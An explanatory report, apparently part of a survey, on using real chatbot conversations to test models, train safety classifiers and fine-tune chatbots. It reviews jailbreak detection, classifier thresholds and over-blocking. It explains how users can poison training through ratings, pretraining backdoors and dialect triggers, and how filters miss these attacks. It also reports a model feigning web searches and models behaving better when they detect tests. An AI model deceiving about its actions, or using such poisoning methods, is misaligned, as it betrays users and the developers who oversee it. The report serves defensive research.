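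All of these attackers are trying to make a model do something it shouldn't, and repeated insults do little to help with that, so they are a poor source of ordinary hostility. Yet Guey and colleagues found that abuse can make some assistants stop doing harmless work, a failure that attackers looking for harmful answers would have no reason to search for. Developers can script abusive users, as that study did, but real conversations would show what made people angry and whether the model recovered. Hostile conversations may therefore have a use separate from stopping jailbreaks. Nobody has compared real and scripted abuse for this purpose.

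### Safety tests built from real traffic

Real conversations are harder to replace in testing than in training. OpenAI introduced a test set called Production Benchmarks because its recent models scored almost perfectly on the older set, which could no longer be used to tell whether a new model was safer. The new set contains conversations representative of difficult examples from real use, and OpenAI built it around cases that existing models were not yet handling well.

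These tests still find weaknesses. In conversations involving gore, GPT-5.5 avoided a disallowed answer 80.0% of the time, but OpenAI reports that the rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.5% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores on hateful content, by contrast, rose from 80.8% for GPT-5.1 to 98.2% for Sol. OpenAI runs the tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect its public products, so they measure the model alone. For Astra, OpenAI also measured unnecessary refusals and found that the model handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer legitimate ones.

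A set of hard cases can't show how often failures will happen in practice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* estimates this from ordinary traffic instead. The researchers randomly sampled conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for various kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the predicted rates with those seen after release.

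The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its actual rate changed by at least half. A test set of deliberately difficult conversations got 7 of the 13 right. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also underestimated the rate of what the researchers called calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In this fault, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

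Models are also less likely to identify real conversations as tests, and they may behave better when they detect a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from a range of conventional tests, including coding, maths and alignment tests. OpenAI says many of its conventional tests also come from real traffic and don't have this problem.

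Filtering would make these forecasts less accurate, because removing every flagged conversation before sampling would leave out many of the situations in which a model is most likely to fail. The study already has some of this bias, because it used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats. Even without a filter, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million, so developers still need hand-picked attacks for rare, severe harms.

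The conversations don't necessarily have to be recent or private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 public WildChat conversations, most of them more than two years old, then used the failure rates to predict those in OpenAI's own traffic. The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

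When old chats were used to predict failures, the errors were about 37 times as large in categories connected with agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Logs from 2023 and 2024 contain few conversations with agents, so they are probably also a poor guide to how people attack agents now.

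## Real conversations in building safety classifiers

A developer can use attacks from a chatbot's logs to train a safety classifier as well as to test the chatbot. The hygiene argument is much weaker here, because a classifier only outputs a label and can't repeat an insult or a dangerous instruction to a user. It needs harmful examples to learn to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, but those examples may not need to come from users.

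### How a safety classifier works

Most current safety classifiers are language models that a developer has retrained to detect harmful text. The developer collects texts, labels each one, and trains the model to score harmful texts higher than harmless ones. The developer then chooses a threshold score above which the system might block the reply, pass the request to a weaker model, or alert a reviewer.

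*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic with two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the chatbot's reply as it appears and can stop it partway through. In the example conversation, the first classifier would have to recognise that the novel is a pretext, while the second could stop the third reply when it reached the working trick.

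Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier not only to label texts but also to predict their next token, to reduce overfitting. Its weights may therefore retain some harmful content, but the system uses only the classifier's score. Training data can still do damage if the labels are wrong, as Ju and colleagues showed with simulated trolls.

### Measuring errors when harm is rare

Recall is the share of harmful messages that a classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on both of these and on how common harmful messages are:

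$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here $b$ is the share of all messages that are harmful, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, reports that 0.04% of sampled user prompts included self-harm, or 400 in a million. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 360 of those 400, but it would also flag 9,996 of the other 999,600 prompts. Only 3.5% of the prompts it flagged would include self-harm.

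Perfect recall would raise the precision to only 3.8%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% instead would raise it to 42%, because there would be about 500 false alarms rather than 10,000. When harm is this rare, a developer has to know a great deal about harmless messages to build a usable classifier. Overall accuracy is useless for measuring progress, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.96% of the time.

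### Training on real prompts

The early evidence strongly favoured real data. *ToxicChat* contains 10,166 prompts that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. The researchers labelled 7.10% of the prompts as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaks. They trained copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, on different datasets and tested each copy on part of ToxicChat.

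| Training data | Precision | Recall | Share of jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% |
| ToxiGen (AI-written statements) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 80.0% |
| ConvAbuse (messages to older chatbots) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 32.3% |
| Six existing datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Two widely used moderation services also missed most of the toxic prompts. OpenAI's flagged 11.7% of them and Perspective flagged 2.7%, although most of what they flagged was toxic. The researchers attribute this to a difference in how people write. People on social media state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, which can sound friendly even when the user wants something toxic.

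The model trained on ToxicChat had an advantage because its training and test prompts came from the same website in the same two weeks. The experiment shows that social media comments were a poor substitute for chatbot prompts in 2023, but it didn't test how well a classifier trained on real prompts would do a year later or on another service.

Markov and colleagues needed to find rare harmful examples in an enormous amount of traffic. They took a large random sample, masked personal information and scored every text with their latest classifier. They then chose texts for people to label in three ways: at random, from those with high scores, and from those with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The random selection matters because the other two methods would miss any new kind of harm to which the classifier gave a low score.

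To test the method, the team scored 500,000 texts in each of three rounds and chose about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the chosen texts were undesirable, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen purely at random. The method found 22 times as many examples of threatening hate speech as random selection did.

In another experiment, the team compared classifiers trained on three datasets: about 90,000 public examples, those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and all of these plus 60,000 examples from real traffic. The scores below summarise precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1.

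| Category | Public data | With synthetic data added | With real traffic also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Harassment | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

Real traffic made a much larger difference than synthetic data. However, the test texts also came from OpenAI's traffic, and the third classifier had more training data than the others. The study also predates ChatGPT, and many of the prompts were long and contained worked examples for the model to follow. The synthetic texts came from simple templates and GPT-3, which produces much worse writing than current models.

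### Training on synthetic examples

Sharma and colleagues showed how much synthetic data had improved by 2025. They started with a "constitution", a list of rules describing what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A model without the usual safety training then wrote requests and replies for each category.

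The researchers expanded this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model invent new attacks. For additional harmless examples, they used material from outside contractors instead of their users' conversations.

The finished system blocked over 95% of 5,681 attacks that used techniques left out of the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation required by 23.7%.

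*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes a system that needs less compute. The main change was to check each reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless in isolation. The system also added a probe, a classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity and uses very little compute. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Paid testers then tried to break each version.

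| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply read together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

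The cost reduction is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. They found only one, but that could be luck. The tests also used different questions and payments. The refusal rates don't separate mistakes from correct refusals, but correct ones should be a small part of ordinary traffic.

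These results show that a developer can build a strong classifier without training it on users' attacks, at least for weapons. Neither study tested insults or harassment, so it's unclear whether the same is true for hostility. Rules can list restricted chemicals fairly precisely, but whether a message is a threat or a joke often depends on the rest of the conversation.

### Ordinary conversations and the threshold

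Even for these systems, developers relied on real conversations to decide how cautious to make them. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an early prototype from Sharma and colleagues, but the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable in a real product.

For the improved version, the researchers chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives below fixed limits on WildChat and on a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then measured refusals on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also used WildChat to set thresholds, and ran the final system on a month of live traffic before reporting its refusal rate. They suggest that training on data closer to real traffic could improve future classifiers.

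Most of the conversations needed to calibrate a safety classifier are harmless, so a company could exclude every abusive conversation and still calibrate it reasonably well. Harmless conversations that look alarming are harder to handle. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more for chemistry-related questions than for other traffic. A filter that deletes every flagged conversation would remove many of the examples needed to find such mistakes, including some of the fiction and quotations that Zeng and colleagues found among flagged messages.

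### Keeping up with new attacks

An unchanged classifier can become less effective as attacks change. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts, but 50%, 20% and 12% of those written in three jailbreak styles that the researchers considered new to it.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied this over a longer period in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month initially missed 0.2% of attacks, but after nine months it missed 5.5%.

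The researchers then retrained a detector every week on new prompts, using its own predictions as the labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of attacks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, about as well as retraining with human labels. It worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's detector could recognise most of the next week's attacks. A developer can train a detector on real attacks without having people read them all, but it has to keep the prompts long enough to do this.

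A sudden change would defeat this method, so Piet and colleagues also tried separating a suspected jailbreak from its request and attaching it to other harmful questions. If a chatbot answered those questions too, the jailbreak was probably real. This test missed 4.1% of attacks even with a higher false-positive rate of 1%, but it found some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector had missed. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a warning system that monitors incoming attacks as a group and raises an alarm when their overall pattern changes.

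The timing in Piet and colleagues' data is partly simulated. They couldn't get traffic from AI companies for privacy reasons, so they estimated the use of many jailbreaks from votes on a website where people shared them. They also left out attacks that unfold over several messages and assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector, so the real decline could be faster.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial classifier from the Chinese company Sangfor that screens traffic for banks and other businesses. When the classifier misses a new threat, staff confirm the problem and supply at least 30 examples. AI models use these to generate about 4,000 synthetic examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains the classifier on a selection. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The previous process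 took 40 to 90 hours.

On test sets built mostly from real traffic, retraining raised recall for gambling-related requests from 42.6% to 98.9% and cut the false-positive rate from 17.8% to 1.5%. For roleplay, the original classifier caught nearly every harmful prompt but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones, and retraining lowered that to 1.7%. Training only on the new examples that were difficult for the original classifier worked less well. For gambling, it gave a recall of 89.9% and a false-positive rate of 8.8%, so a developer shouldn't build its training set from failures alone.

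Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language in which the AI models could not write good examples. Real conversations would presumably have been more valuable there.

Live traffic was only one of Sangfor's sources for new jailbreaks, along with customers, its own testers, research papers and online forums. Traffic was more important for new harmful topics. For instance, a bank noticed that the classifier was allowing requests for help with gambling. These prompts contain no tricks, so a detector that looks for strange wording will miss them. Ming and colleagues tested the method from *AdaptiveGuard*, which retrains when a prompt looks unusual, and it never reacted to two of the three new topics.

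A few dozen real examples may therefore be enough to start an update, and the rest can be synthetic. Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each new threat, partly so that attackers can't easily feed the system false examples.

### Blocking too much on purpose

False positives can result from a developer's choice rather than a lack of good data. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for areas including biology and cybersecurity. If one of them flags a request in the Claude apps, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic wrote that it had "prioritized robustness and coverage" to launch sooner and would improve precision afterwards.

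*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the less capable model took over on roughly 8% of the tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Ordinary users would have seen far fewer refusals, since these were test questions.

Anthropic calls this extra caution a safety margin. The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Widening the margin can also be a quick response to a new attack. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more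 often.

Two months after launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model by about 85%. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts, then retrained it on new data produced from those rules. It credited the clearer rules and did not mention using customers' conversations, although its policy allows it to train safety models on flagged chats.

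Some requests would be hard to classify even with unlimited conversations to learn from. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and puts penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) in a high-risk category between those two. An authorised tester and a criminal can send identical messages, and a classifier that sees only the text can't tell them apart. Anthropic therefore plans to keep blocking such requests until it has better ways to give only legitimate users access.

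### The people who read the examples

Human labelling requires someone to read the harmful text, and better methods of selecting examples can make that job worse. With Markov and colleagues' method, a batch of 2,000 texts would contain about 800 undesirable ones, compared with 68 in a random batch. The selected batch is more efficient for training a classifier, but it exposes labellers to almost 12 times as much disturbing material.

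The *ToxicChat* researchers labelled the prompts themselves because the material was sensitive and might contain personal information. All of them agreed to do so knowing they would read toxic text. They saved about 60% of the work by filtering out prompts that Perspective rated clearly harmless, which still kept nearly all the toxic ones.

Synthetic data can reduce the exposure more. If a model writes an example to illustrate a particular rule, the example already has a label, so people need to check only a sample. Automatic labels also worked well for Piet and colleagues. But developers still need people to settle unclear cases, which Markov and colleagues discussed with labellers in regular meetings.

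Anthropic hires people through outside platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. It says it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces, and that its contracts require them to follow its wellness standards for crowd workers. The Fable 5 system card doesn't describe those standards, so outsiders can't tell from it how much abusive material one person may have to read or what help is available afterwards.

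## Users who try to corrupt the training

A user who poisons training data puts malicious examples into the data a model learns from, in order to change how a later model answers other people. The effect may not be visible until the developer releases an update. A jailbreak targets a model that has finished training, which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call evasion in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. The person sending it usually wants one answer, and the attack ends when the model gives it or refuses.

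Some poisoners want to make a model worse in general, and others want it to get one subject wrong. Others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally in any test that lacks the trigger.

One conversation can serve both purposes. In the example conversation, the user gets a working trick by framing the request as a scene in a novel, and the thumbs up could make a later model more likely to give that trick to others.

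### What a user controls

Users can affect a chatbot's training data only through their own messages and ratings, since the model writes the replies. How much influence this gives them depends on what the developer does with the conversation.

| What the developer trains on | What the user controls | What else the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcripts, with user messages unmasked | The text of every message | Nothing |
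| The model's logged replies | The prompts | The current model writes the bad reply |
| Replies and their ratings | The prompts and the ratings | The current model writes the bad reply at least some of the time |
| Prompts with newly written replies | The prompts | The model that writes the new replies produces a bad one |

In every case, the poisoned conversations also have to get past the developer's filters in sufficient numbers.

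*Optimus* (2025), which proposes a defence for chatbots that developers keep fine-tuning, considers attackers who pose as ordinary users and hold toxic conversations. It cites earlier work in which a training set with 1% toxic examples was enough to make a chatbot toxic. A toxicity filter is a sensible defence against that attack, but users can also poison the training data through their ratings, without any toxic text.

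For a rating to do this, the prompt should resemble the questions that the attacker expects other people to ask. The model must also sometimes give the bad answer, so that the attacker can vote for it. If the model already gives that answer every time, the vote changes little.

### An attack with 200 votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with no special access could meet these conditions. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a sentence that treats an invented animal, the wag, as real and one that doesn't, then votes for the first sentence whenever it appears. GPT-5 produced the attacker's sentence 43% of the time, and two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, produced it 47% and 68% of the time.

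The researchers then simulated the resulting feedback with a training set of 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of preferences. They trained Zephyr on it with KTO, a method that makes upvoted replies more likely and downvoted replies less likely. Training changes the model's weights, so any effect would reach everyone who used the model.

When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about wags, the original model chose the false one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had added an ordinary question such as "What is a wag?" to each prompt. The attack also worked with false financial news, such as an invented stock market crash. Poisoning raised the rate at which the model chose false headlines from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed,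 so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the attack.

The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the data. About 100 were enough to have a statistically significant effect on the financial questions. When Hillel and colleagues diluted them with 100 times as many ordinary examples, up to 10,000, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, the model went back to its earlier answers about wags and financial news. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its open-ended answers were poisoned too. An attacker who could write the training examples directly, instead of voting on the model's own replies, could poison 93% of them. Limiting attackers to votes therefore protected the model considerably against new false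 beliefs.

In a test where an attacker voted for code that switched off a standard security check, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks left the check off. The researchers suggest that votes can more easily reinforce something a model already knows how to do than make it accept a claim that contradicts what it knows.

The experiment used small open models rather than a live service, and the researchers say that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. A company would also have far more ordinary feedback. Meta studied 94,428 ratings of BlenderBot 3, so 100 poisoned votes would have made up about 0.1% of that data, roughly a tenth of the lowest share in the dilution test. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned votes rather than their share, the extra feedback may not protect the model, but nobody has tested this at that scale.

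### Other experiments with poisoned preferences

In most research on poisoned preferences, the attacker has more power than a chatbot user. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reviews several such studies. In one, RankPoison, a dishonest annotator reversed some judgements about which of two answers was better, and the resulting model wrote unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a trigger word. In another, PoisonBench, small increases in the share of poisoned preferences could cause disproportionately large changes in behaviour.

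A model can learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make two models express negative views of AI whenever the subject came up. The researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs of better and worse answers. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with the Pythia model and 7% with the Qwen model.

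The training method offers one explanation. It was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which for each pair minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is an answer's probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the difference in brackets grows. If training makes the rejected answer a thousand times less likely, the difference grows by 6.9, even if the preferred answer's probability stays at one in a million. The model has then learned the preference but will still almost never write the attacker's answer.

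Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO. They describe its effect as comparable to KTO's, but their figures for DPO are much lower, at 11% for the choice between two statements and 5% for open-ended answers.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied the question mathematically. Their attacker looks for the smallest set of added preferences, $D$, that brings the trained model close enough to a target:

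$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \pi^\dagger - \pi^L \rVert_1 \leq \epsilon$$

In this formula, $\pi^\dagger$ is the behaviour the attacker wants, $\pi^L$ is the behaviour the model learns, and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap the attacker will accept. The analysis suggests that the further the attacker's target is from the model's original behaviour, the more DPO tends to keep the model near that behaviour, compared with the older approach of training a reward model first.

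However, Nika and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole training setup and can construct almost any pair of answers, neither of which is true of a chatbot user. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) adds that preference labels affect a model less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards. An attacker who can only reverse existing labels also can't add new comparisons.

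Once poisoned data has corrupted a model, more training on the same data doesn't necessarily undo the damage. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports an attack that poisoned 8% of the preference data for a small model that answers questions about images. In two of the three tasks, the attack was strong by the second pass through the data and remained so through the fifth. Every pass included the poison, so we can't infer much about whether clean data would have repaired the model.

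Safety classifiers can be poisoned too. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that retrains a classifier on newly collected jailbreaks. They found that poisoning about 1% of the training data could make the classifier block nearly all harmless prompts of a chosen kind or miss most attacks that carried a hidden signal.

### The 250-document result

The best-known recent result on poisoning concerns pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. They also varied the amount of clean data and ran each setup three times, training 72 models in all.

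The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough.

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. If the number of documents needed stays nearly constant, large models become easier to attack, because larger datasets offer more places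 to hide the same few documents.

This experiment doesn't show that 250 bad chats can corrupt a chatbot, because the attackers wrote whole documents for the model to predict, whereas loss masking usually keeps a chatbot from learning to produce its users' words. Gibberish is also a low-stakes behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

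Another experiment by Souly and colleagues is closer to chatbot training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the number of harmless examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Answering harmful requests is more dangerous than producing gibberish, but the attacker supplied both the requests and the harmful answers. A chatbot user would first have to get the model to write those answers, and the developer would have to keep them as training targets.

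Abbas and colleagues showed that a dialect, not only an unusual phrase, can act as a trigger. They fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions plus a few prompts in African-American English, each paired with a reply based on a racist stereotype. With 1% of the data poisoned, a 1-billion-parameter model gave markedly more toxic answers to prompts in that dialect, while its answers to the same prompts in standard English changed little. A developer who tested only standard English would probably miss the problem. But the poisoned replies were openly offensive, so a filter that checked replies could have caught many of them before training.

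Attackers can also corrupt training data without using chat logs. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) finds that text planted on websites by outsiders can end up in pretraining data in practical quantities. Models for languages with little online text may be especially exposed, because an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of the data. Excluding every abusive conversation from a company's own logs would not prevent this.

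### SafetyMix, an early test of filters

The most detailed study of how to filter out malicious users dates from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Ju and colleagues at Meta used a benchmark called SafetyMix to train a safety classifier on labels from simulated honest users and trolls. The messages came from paid crowdworkers, and the researchers changed the labels to imitate different kinds of troll. Each simulated user contributed about ten messages, so a training set represented only about 20 users.

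The filter that worked best combined two checks:

1. The developer divides the data into parts and trains a checking model on all but one of them. That model predicts the labels in the remaining part. The developer repeats this until every message has a prediction.
2. If too many of a user's labels disagree with the predictions, the developer removes everything from that user.
3. For the remaining users, the developer removes only the individual messages whose labels disagree.
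4. The final classifier trains on what is left.

The researchers compared this with filters that used only one of the checks, and with a perfect filter that knew which labels were false. The table gives the classifier's error rate after training. Half the users were trolls in every row except the first.

| What the trolls did | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user | Filter by both | Perfect filter |
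|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Gave the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Did the same with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Marked everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Often labelled at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Sent only hidden unsafe text and marked it safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

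Removing whole users, on its own, discarded too much, because most trolls sometimes gave correct labels. Checking only individual messages did not account for the fact that a user who gave one false label had often given others. The combined filter did at least as well as either check alone against every kind of troll, and it did little harm when there were no trolls.

The last row is the important exception. It covers what the researchers called gaslight trolls, who sent messages that were unsafe in meaning but contained no obvious bad words, and marked every one as safe. For this group, the combined filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of such messages. The checking model was trained on the same poisoned data, so it had little basis for detecting the false labels.

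That can't fully explain why filtering by user raised the error rate to 38%, since this filter removed no honest messages and caught 63% of the poisoned ones. Because there were so few users and messages, the exact figures are less reliable than the general finding that a filter can increase errors when an attack is subtle. Half the users were trolls, which is an extreme case, and they were corrupting a small classifier rather than a chatbot.

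### What BlenderBot 3 users did

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes early results from the public website for Meta's chatbot of the same name. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be bad, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. People who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more.

Ju and colleagues tried to find the bad messages in a sample of 527, using a score that combined each message with others from the same person:

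$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(U(x) \setminus x)$$

Here $f(x)$ measures how trustworthy the message $x$ looks by itself, $g$ is the average for the user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. For various values of $\alpha$, this score identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone. The test covered offensive and low-quality messages, so it did not measure how well the score would identify dishonest ratings.

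Users rated more honestly than their messages might suggest. Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The test was stricter for likes because a single dislike among three crowdworkers counted as a dislike. The researchers did not know how many of the disagreements came from trolls.

Xu and colleagues later looked separately at adversarial conversations. In these, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked and 76.6% of those they had not rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. Likes were therefore less informative in adversarial conversations, although crowdworkers still approved of liked replies more often than unrated ones.

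Removing users whose ratings looked unreliable improved a reward model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training it on 22,928 crowdworker labels instead gave 88.8%, and combining those labels with the filtered ratings gave 89.2%. Paying people to label a smaller set of replies helped much more than filtering users. But these figures measure average accuracy on a mixture of careless and hostile users, and a determined attacker who targeted one subject could do damage without noticeably lowering the average.

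### Poison that looks harmless

Excluding visibly abusive conversations would not have stopped the attack by Hillel and colleagues. Its prompts contained no insults, threats or requests for harmful material. The false claims about a made-up animal looked innocent, and the insecure code was ordinary code with one setting changed. The gaslight trolls in SafetyMix also avoided the words a simple filter detects.

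An attacker who wants to influence training also has a good reason to stay polite. If the user in the example conversation wanted to corrupt the training, they could leave out the insults and give the same thumbs up in a new chat.

To find poisoned votes, a developer could group similar prompts, check whether their ratings all favor the same kind of answer, and have someone verify those answers. Unlike detecting abuse, this requires the developer to examine conversations that look harmless.

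None of these studies documents a deployed chatbot that users corrupted through ratings. The nearest public case is Tay, though it is unclear how much of its behavior came from learning. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would be hard to notice and a company that found one might not announce it.

### User histories and de-linking

Filtering by user conflicts with de-linking, which means removing the connection between a conversation and the account it came from. Companies such as Anthropic do this to protect privacy. After de-linking, the developer can't calculate $g$ in the formula above and can judge only the message itself. With the standard trolls in SafetyMix, filtering by message alone left an error rate of 19%, compared with 12% for the combined filter. The difference could be smaller with real ratings, since user-level filtering helped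 little in BlenderBot 3.

A developer could calculate a trust score for each account and remove unreliable ratings before de-linking the remaining conversations from their accounts. This keeps most of the benefit of checking by account, but the developer can't repeat the check later. If someone discovers a new kind of poisoning six months after de-linking, the developer can't use one poisoned conversation to find others from the same account in that dataset.

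Replacing each account name with a random code would keep one person's conversations together without directly showing whose they are. But it would protect privacy less than de-linking does, because a long series of chats can reveal who wrote them even without a name.

Account histories are a limited defence. An attacker who spread 200 votes over 100 accounts would need only two from each, and could hide them among normal conversations. Comparing the content of rated replies across all users would be more useful against that attack, and would still be possible after de-linking.

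## Uses between full inclusion and full exclusion

A developer that finds a harmful conversation in its logs has several options between training on the full transcript and deleting it. It can keep the user's message and discard the reply, train the model to avoid the reply, or attach a warning label to it. It can also rewrite the conversation, or use it only to build a classifier or a test. Most of these methods depend on someone correctly identifying which part of the conversation is bad.

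### Replacing the answer

The simplest method is to keep the user's message as a prompt and train the model on a new reply. If the user's messages are masked, the model doesn't learn to produce the insults or the old answer. In the example conversation, the new third reply could contain the scene from the novel without a working method.

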